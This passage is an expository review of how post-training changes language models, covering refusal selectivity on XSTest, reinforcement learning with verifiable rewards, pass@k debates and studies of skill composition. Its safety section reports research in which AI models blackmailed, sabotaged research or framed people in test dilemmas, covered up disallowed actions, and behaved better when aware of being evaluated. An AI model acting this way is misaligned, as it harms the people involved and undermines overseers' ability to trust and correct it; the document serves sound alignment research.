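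A model may also represent harm internally without this affecting its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and trained probes on the activations there. The probes separated harmful replies from harmless ones increasingly well as the reply went on. The signal was much weaker at the last token the model had generated before the markers. The shallow change that Qi and colleagues measured in the output may therefore understate what the model represents internally. But as with backtracking in Llama, a direction found in the activations doesn't necessarily influence what the model writes.

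### Apologies and reasoning on paired requests

Wang and colleagues tested refusals with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language. One safe request asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. They sampled eight replies to each request from the base model Olmo-3-7B, with no prefill, with "I'm sorry", and with the opening that had worked best in mathematics. The second-to-last column below shows the difference between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests, a simple measure of how selective the model is.

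| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Difference | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 50.8 | 27.3% |
| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 10.3 | 0.1% |
| Reasoning opening | 81.9% | 4.2% | 77.7 | 0.2% |

The apology made the model refuse almost all requests, both safe and unsafe. It produced the highest refusal rate in the table and the lowest selectivity. If only unsafe requests were tested, it would look like nearly perfect safety training.

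The reasoning opening raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 26 points without raising refusals of safe ones. In the examples, the model considers the request before replying. It plans an explanation for the Python question and recognises that the unsafe request is illegal. Because the weights were the same throughout, the base model must already have had much of the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The improvement is therefore an elicitation gain in judgement, whereas the apology mostly led the model to refuse regardless of the request.

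Separate labels for refusal and harm matter here too, because a reply can discuss a dangerous subject, or misunderstand the request, without giving harmful help. With the reasoning opening, the model didn't refuse 18% of the unsafe requests, but WildGuard labelled only about 1% of those unrefused replies harmful, compared with 62% when the model chose its own opening.

The base model's 56.3% came without any safety training, though its earlier training data did include refusals. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the pretraining and mid-training sources that contain paragraphs beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". The model's activations moved closer to those for such documents after the apology, and closer to those for worked reasoning after the reasoning opening. The base model could therefore already produce some of the refusals that a developer might credit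 to safety training.

The benefit of the reasoning opening may be limited to Olmo. The apology had similar effects in two Qwen base models, but the reasoning opening didn't make them more selective. The 4.2% refusal rate on safe requests may be slightly too low. 19% of the replies to those requests reached the length limit, and some may have been cut off during planning, before they could refuse.

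### Demonstrations and reasons

A single reply tests only a narrow part of a model's judgement, and AI companies also want their models to behave well as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, took such an action in 22% of cases on average.

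The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell to 15%. They then generated new responses under an instruction to think about ethics and openness, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it tended to explain its values instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

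The graders counted what the model did, so a more thoughtful tone alone couldn't have lowered the rate. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instruction may also have changed the length or quality of the responses.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on data that looked much less like the test. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, and the assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the dilemmas as training on the 85 million tokens of cases resembling them. It also gave the best result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior, where they report that training on the cases resembling the test brought no improvement.

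The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of bad behavior rose from about 1% to 19%, so generic conversations about ethics would probably not have had the same effect.

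Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios, so the model can't simply have copied the right action from them.

Another of their findings resembles the effect of a response's opening. In the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a different name. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so some of the good behavior apparently depended on a cue that linked the scenario to the character Anthropic had trained.

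### How far safety training carries

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of the team's experience rather than a measured rate, but the team can examine the models and their training closely. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

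One reason may be that examples of good behavior fit more than one lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Similarly, a model trained on correct refusals can learn to avoid a kind of harm or to avoid certain words, and it would score the same on requests like the training examples in either case.

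Training against a test can improve a model's behaviour beyond that test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, while preserving general ability. The agents optimised for several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

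This contradicts Kutasov and colleagues' result less directly than it may seem to. The agents could try many methods and keep the best, and using several benchmarks makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. Researchers also already knew how to measure the problems. Together, the two studies suggest that the variety of the training and the choice of method matter more than whether the training data resemble a test.

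### Controls for a safety score

The most informative addition to a refusal test is a matching set of harmless requests. Olmo's base model, prefilled with a fixed apology, refused 99.4% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, so a 99% refusal rate doesn't show that a trained model can tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. To show that, the trained model must also answer the harmless requests that the prefilled base model refuses. Researchers can use any base model they can prefill as a control, with very little effort, and report both its refusal rates beside those of the trained model.

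The grader should read the whole reply and record refusal and harm separately. It also needs checking, because it is itself a trained model and may respond to an apologetic tone. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF than when they used a language model told what to look for. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how to behave in such dilemmas. People should therefore read a sample of replies, particularly those where the grader and a phrase matcher disagree.

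Some tests should differ from the training data in more than subject. The advice conversations and the blackmail dilemmas differ in who faces the problem, whether the model has tools and what it has to gain. A model could much more easily use a learned phrase to pass a test made up of new dangerous questions in the same chat format. Small changes to one scenario, such as giving the AI another name, are also useful because they can reveal that the model depends on cues that shouldn't matter.

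Even an unfamiliar scenario can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like its own tests, had a misalignment score of 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the score rose to about 8% when Anthropic researchers steered the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated.

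## Gains that format cannot explain

Some gains remain after researchers have removed every format effect they can find. The 32-billion-parameter DAPO model beat its base model on multiple-choice questions, and almost none of that gain came from format. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after Wang and Heckel trained every model for the test. These models give better answers, but the improvement counts as a competence gain only if the base model could not have produced those answers, and researchers disagree about how to show that.

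### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute by giving base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them on all the mathematics tests, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests of coding and of reasoning about images gave similar results. If training had made new problems solvable, the trained models should have stayed ahead with more attempts.

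In a training run that Yue and colleagues tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. A better prompt would probably have helped the base models more than the trained ones, so using this simple prompt doesn't weaken the result.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses, using perplexity:

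perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for text the model is certain to write. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the trained model's reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k curves because it covers only two AIME problems and because perplexity is averaged over tokens, so a few unlikely tokens can have little effect on it. If a 1,000-token solution depends on 20 tokens to which the base model gives a 30% chance each, and the base model is certain of the rest, the perplexity is only 1.02, although the base model would almost never write that solution.

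### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k is good at setting upper limits on what a model can do under one sampling setup. If a model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem under that setup is below about 0.3%. A success is harder to interpret, because the checking program checks only the answer.

Suppose neither the base model nor the trained model can solve a certain AIME problem. The base model guesses, spreading its answers evenly over 200 plausible numbers that include the right one, so in 1,024 attempts it has a 99% chance of giving the right answer at least once. The trained model gives the same wrong answer every time. Under pass@1024, the problem then counts as solved for the base model but not for the trained one, and training appears to have removed an ability that the base model never had.

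To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole crossover, though six AIME problems are a very small sample. The coding results are stronger evidence, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

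Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied the same check on a much larger scale. They kept the pass@k formula but replaced c, the number of correct answers, with d, the number of responses in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Qwen2.5-32B was compared with the DAPO model trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 23, where the base model soon found sound solutions,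 and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution, compared three voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But they count reasoning as correct only if it is both accurate and complete, so a base model that skips steps loses credit even when its idea is right. Part of the gap could therefore be a style effect.

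They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's responses use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.26. Under GRPO's formula, sound responses get an average advantage of about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument fails if a model's flawed methods usually give the right answer. Even when it holds, it predicts that sound reasoning becomes more common, which would also happen if training only elicited abilities the model already had.

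The protection is incomplete in practice too, because a response with flawed reasoning still earns the full reward if its answer happens to be correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model soon answered most of the easy training problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Longer training

Most training runs may be too short to produce anything new. ProRL, a 2025 method, continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can move the model. Its developers reported that this expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had already learned from R1's solutions,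 so the comparison isn't with a base model.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several of ProRL's developers, compared ProRL's second version with its starting model on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions at least once. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

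The results for ProRL's first version show how much the picture depends on the number of attempts.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Colouring a graph | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The AIME row provides almost no evidence about reasoning, because guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would score over 99.9% with 8,192 attempts, more than either model. Chance also affects which questions are solved, since even two identical models would differ on questions they rarely solve. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses.

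The variety of the guesses is a more likely source of bias. Wu and colleagues found that some RLVR models concentrate on fewer final answers, which would make them less likely to guess correctly by chance. Some of the 175 losses may therefore be problems that were previously solved by lucky guesses. The 48 gains are harder to dismiss, and 39 of them were outside mathematics. On three puzzle tasks, ProRL's first version stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tried.

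Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the model's ability to solve problems over many attempts than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with both methods and tested it on Minerva. Reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.1%). Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

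### Teaching a model to combine functions

When a model is tested on a public benchmark, nobody knows what its base model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), where it must apply one function to the result of another. They tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

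| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model is trained on them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never been trained on more than two together.

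Format is a poor explanation for these gains. The first row serves as a format control. That model practised the same kind of answer and reached about 90% on single functions, but it could barely combine them. Guessing is also unlikely, since the answer is a whole string. Yuan and colleagues also found large gains in pass@k on problems where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero. They argue that benchmarks mixing easy and hard problems hide such gains, because on the easy ones the base model can only become more consistent.

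The model may have learned something quite general. After practising string functions, it solved 35% of the harder problems in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, provided it had already learned the game's basic steps. But a good prompt might also elicit a general habit of working from the inside out. The strongest control would be to tell the starting model to write down each intermediate string before applying the next function.

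Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples, while rejection fine-tuning improved early and then stalled.

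### Why other composition studies disagree

Several similar experiments found no such learning. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each skill but seldom improved the model's ability to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems requiring a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute these failures to training that never rewarded combinations, and their own single-function run failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

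But rewarding combinations isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chained algebra problems brought no improvement unless the model had first seen examples of two-part chains. With those examples, it extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result with four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning left the model below 3%. Supervised practice on combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to about 50%.

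Qu offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Reinforcement learning needs some complete successes to reward, so its effect depends on how often the starting model already produces them. One example is Qwen3-1.7B, which had mastered two string operations but not their combination.

| Examples of combinations | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
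| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With no examples, the model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward. With 300 examples, training mostly made it more consistent. The middle row is the best evidence that the model learned something new. Pass@64 rose by 30 points there, and the checking program required every intermediate string to be right, so a correct format or a lucky answer would have earned no reward.

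Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing in any of the three small models Qu tested when they had learned only one of the two operations. Qu calls this state acquisition-limited, meaning that the model lacks an operation and not only the ability to combine operations. The distinction is less clear in practice, because after 300 examples of combinations, some models used the missing operation correctly inside a chain but still failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu therefore can't show that measuring the separate skills improves predictions beyond counting complete successes.

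Work on ordinary mathematics also provides some evidence. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on single problems, scoring 69.4% against 40.3% at 4B parameters and 78.4% against 58.5% at 30B. Some of that advantage could come from practice with chained questions, which the comparison models lacked. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of Countdown solutions. Its model learned to build expressions with shapes it hadn't seen in training, but it still struggled with certain lopsided shapes, so it had not learned a fully general method.

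### Fewer mistakes in causal reasoning

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a longer calculation improve. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, which ones influence which, and with what probabilities. Some questions are about how likely a variable is to be "yes" after another variable is observed, and others are about how likely it would be if the other variable were forced to a value. The hardest, counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if one variable had been different, given what was actually observed.

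RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning on the first two kinds of question in 7B and 32B models. The comparison is unfair because the supervised models learned to give the probability without reasoning first. A 32B model with no extra training did better on these questions than the supervised one when prompted to reason.

The changes within the RLVR models are more informative. To answer a question, a model must sum probabilities over the variables that the question doesn't mention. Summing over eight variables at once takes 256 terms, while removing one or two at a time keeps each sum short. Lu and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, label 80 responses per kind of question. After RLVR, the larger models more often removed variables a few at a time, and they made fewer derivation errors, such as treating related variables as independent. These rates are approximate, since one of the researchers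 agreed with o4-mini on only 25 of 30 error labels. Tidier formatting can't explain the drop in derivation errors, though the change of method looks like elicitation.

The failures fit Qu's explanation. The 3B model rarely succeeded when it worked through a problem, and it learned during training to skip the working and state a number. On counterfactual questions, the models never tried the standard technique, before or after reinforcement learning, and hints about it in the prompt hardly helped.

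### How-to instructions and pretraining

Varying the base model is another way to rule out format. A new layout should be about as easy to teach at any stage of pretraining, while better content should depend on what the model already knows. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practical instructions collected from web pages. A model is given a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and an 8B judge checks the instructions it writes for any failure that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For example, instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment fail if they leave out a required 30-day wait for the co-owners. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time.

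One study applied the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points to every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint at 10% of pretraining and 20.3 points to the one at the end. Every checkpoint had already been trained on the required layout during supervised fine-tuning, and formatting errors, measured separately, level off early in pretraining. A format effect therefore doesn't predict this pattern.

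A second diagnostic varies the training topics. If reinforcement learning taught only a layout, training on a few topics should help about equally on all 14. Gains from better content should depend more on which topics were in the training set. Chang, Lo and colleagues conclude from their tests that format can't explain the gains.

They also considered whether longer answers or memorisation could explain the gains. Without a reward for matching the reference length, the models wrote up to 1.5 times as much and appeared to improve even more, so the main runs kept that reward. In those runs, three finished models gained 10 to 13 points, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as outside judges, confirmed the improvement. In the memorisation test, Olmo 3 7B was trained on the source pages up to ten times during mid-training. Its perplexity on those pages fell from 10.4 to 1.4, but its score rose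 by at most 3.3 points.

None of this rules out elicitation. A model trained on more text has more knowledge for reinforcement learning to draw out, and Chang, Lo and colleagues interpret the pattern as amplification of pretrained capabilities.

### Changes of strategy

In the how-to experiments, the size of the gain depended on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that whether performance rises or falls can also vary. They trained Qwen3-14B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Pass@1024 usually fell in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle the Qwen model seldom solved, its pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0% and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed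 the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a coding test.

A language model sorted the two Qwen models' solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 responses per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16. In one coding problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

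Sixteen samples are too few to treat that 12.7% as the share of new competence. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 responses. A second set of 16 responses from the same base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% is evidence of new competence only if it exceeds that share.

Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically how pass@k can rise without any new strategy. They split the probability of a response much as Wang and colleagues did, but use the choice of strategy instead of the opening words. In their account, training removes the strategies that the training problems don't favour, and the rest keep their relative frequencies. Suppose only one strategy solves a problem, and the base model picks it once in 5,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 18.5%. If training removes strategies that made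 up 95% of the attempts, the model picks the useful one once in 250, and pass@1024 rises to 98%. If training removes the useful strategy instead, pass@1024 falls to zero. A higher pass@1024 is therefore good evidence of better access to solutions, but not proof that the base model lacked them.

### Small open models and frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, which researchers can train and sample themselves. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies use models with no more than 32 billion weights because of the cost. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce larger gains. Longer training can matter even in small models, as it did for the 1.5B Qwen model whose lenient score improved clearly only in a much longer run.

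In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, some with computer-checked proofs. Putting an answer in the expected place or guessing luckily can't produce such a proof, so the finished systems must be very competent, but the proofs don't show how much of that competence came from post-training. Companies rarely publish comparisons of the same frontier model before and after each stage of training. A small Qwen model's failure to combine two string operations is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can add to a frontier model. A frontier model's proof also doesn't show that the small model's gains were new competence.
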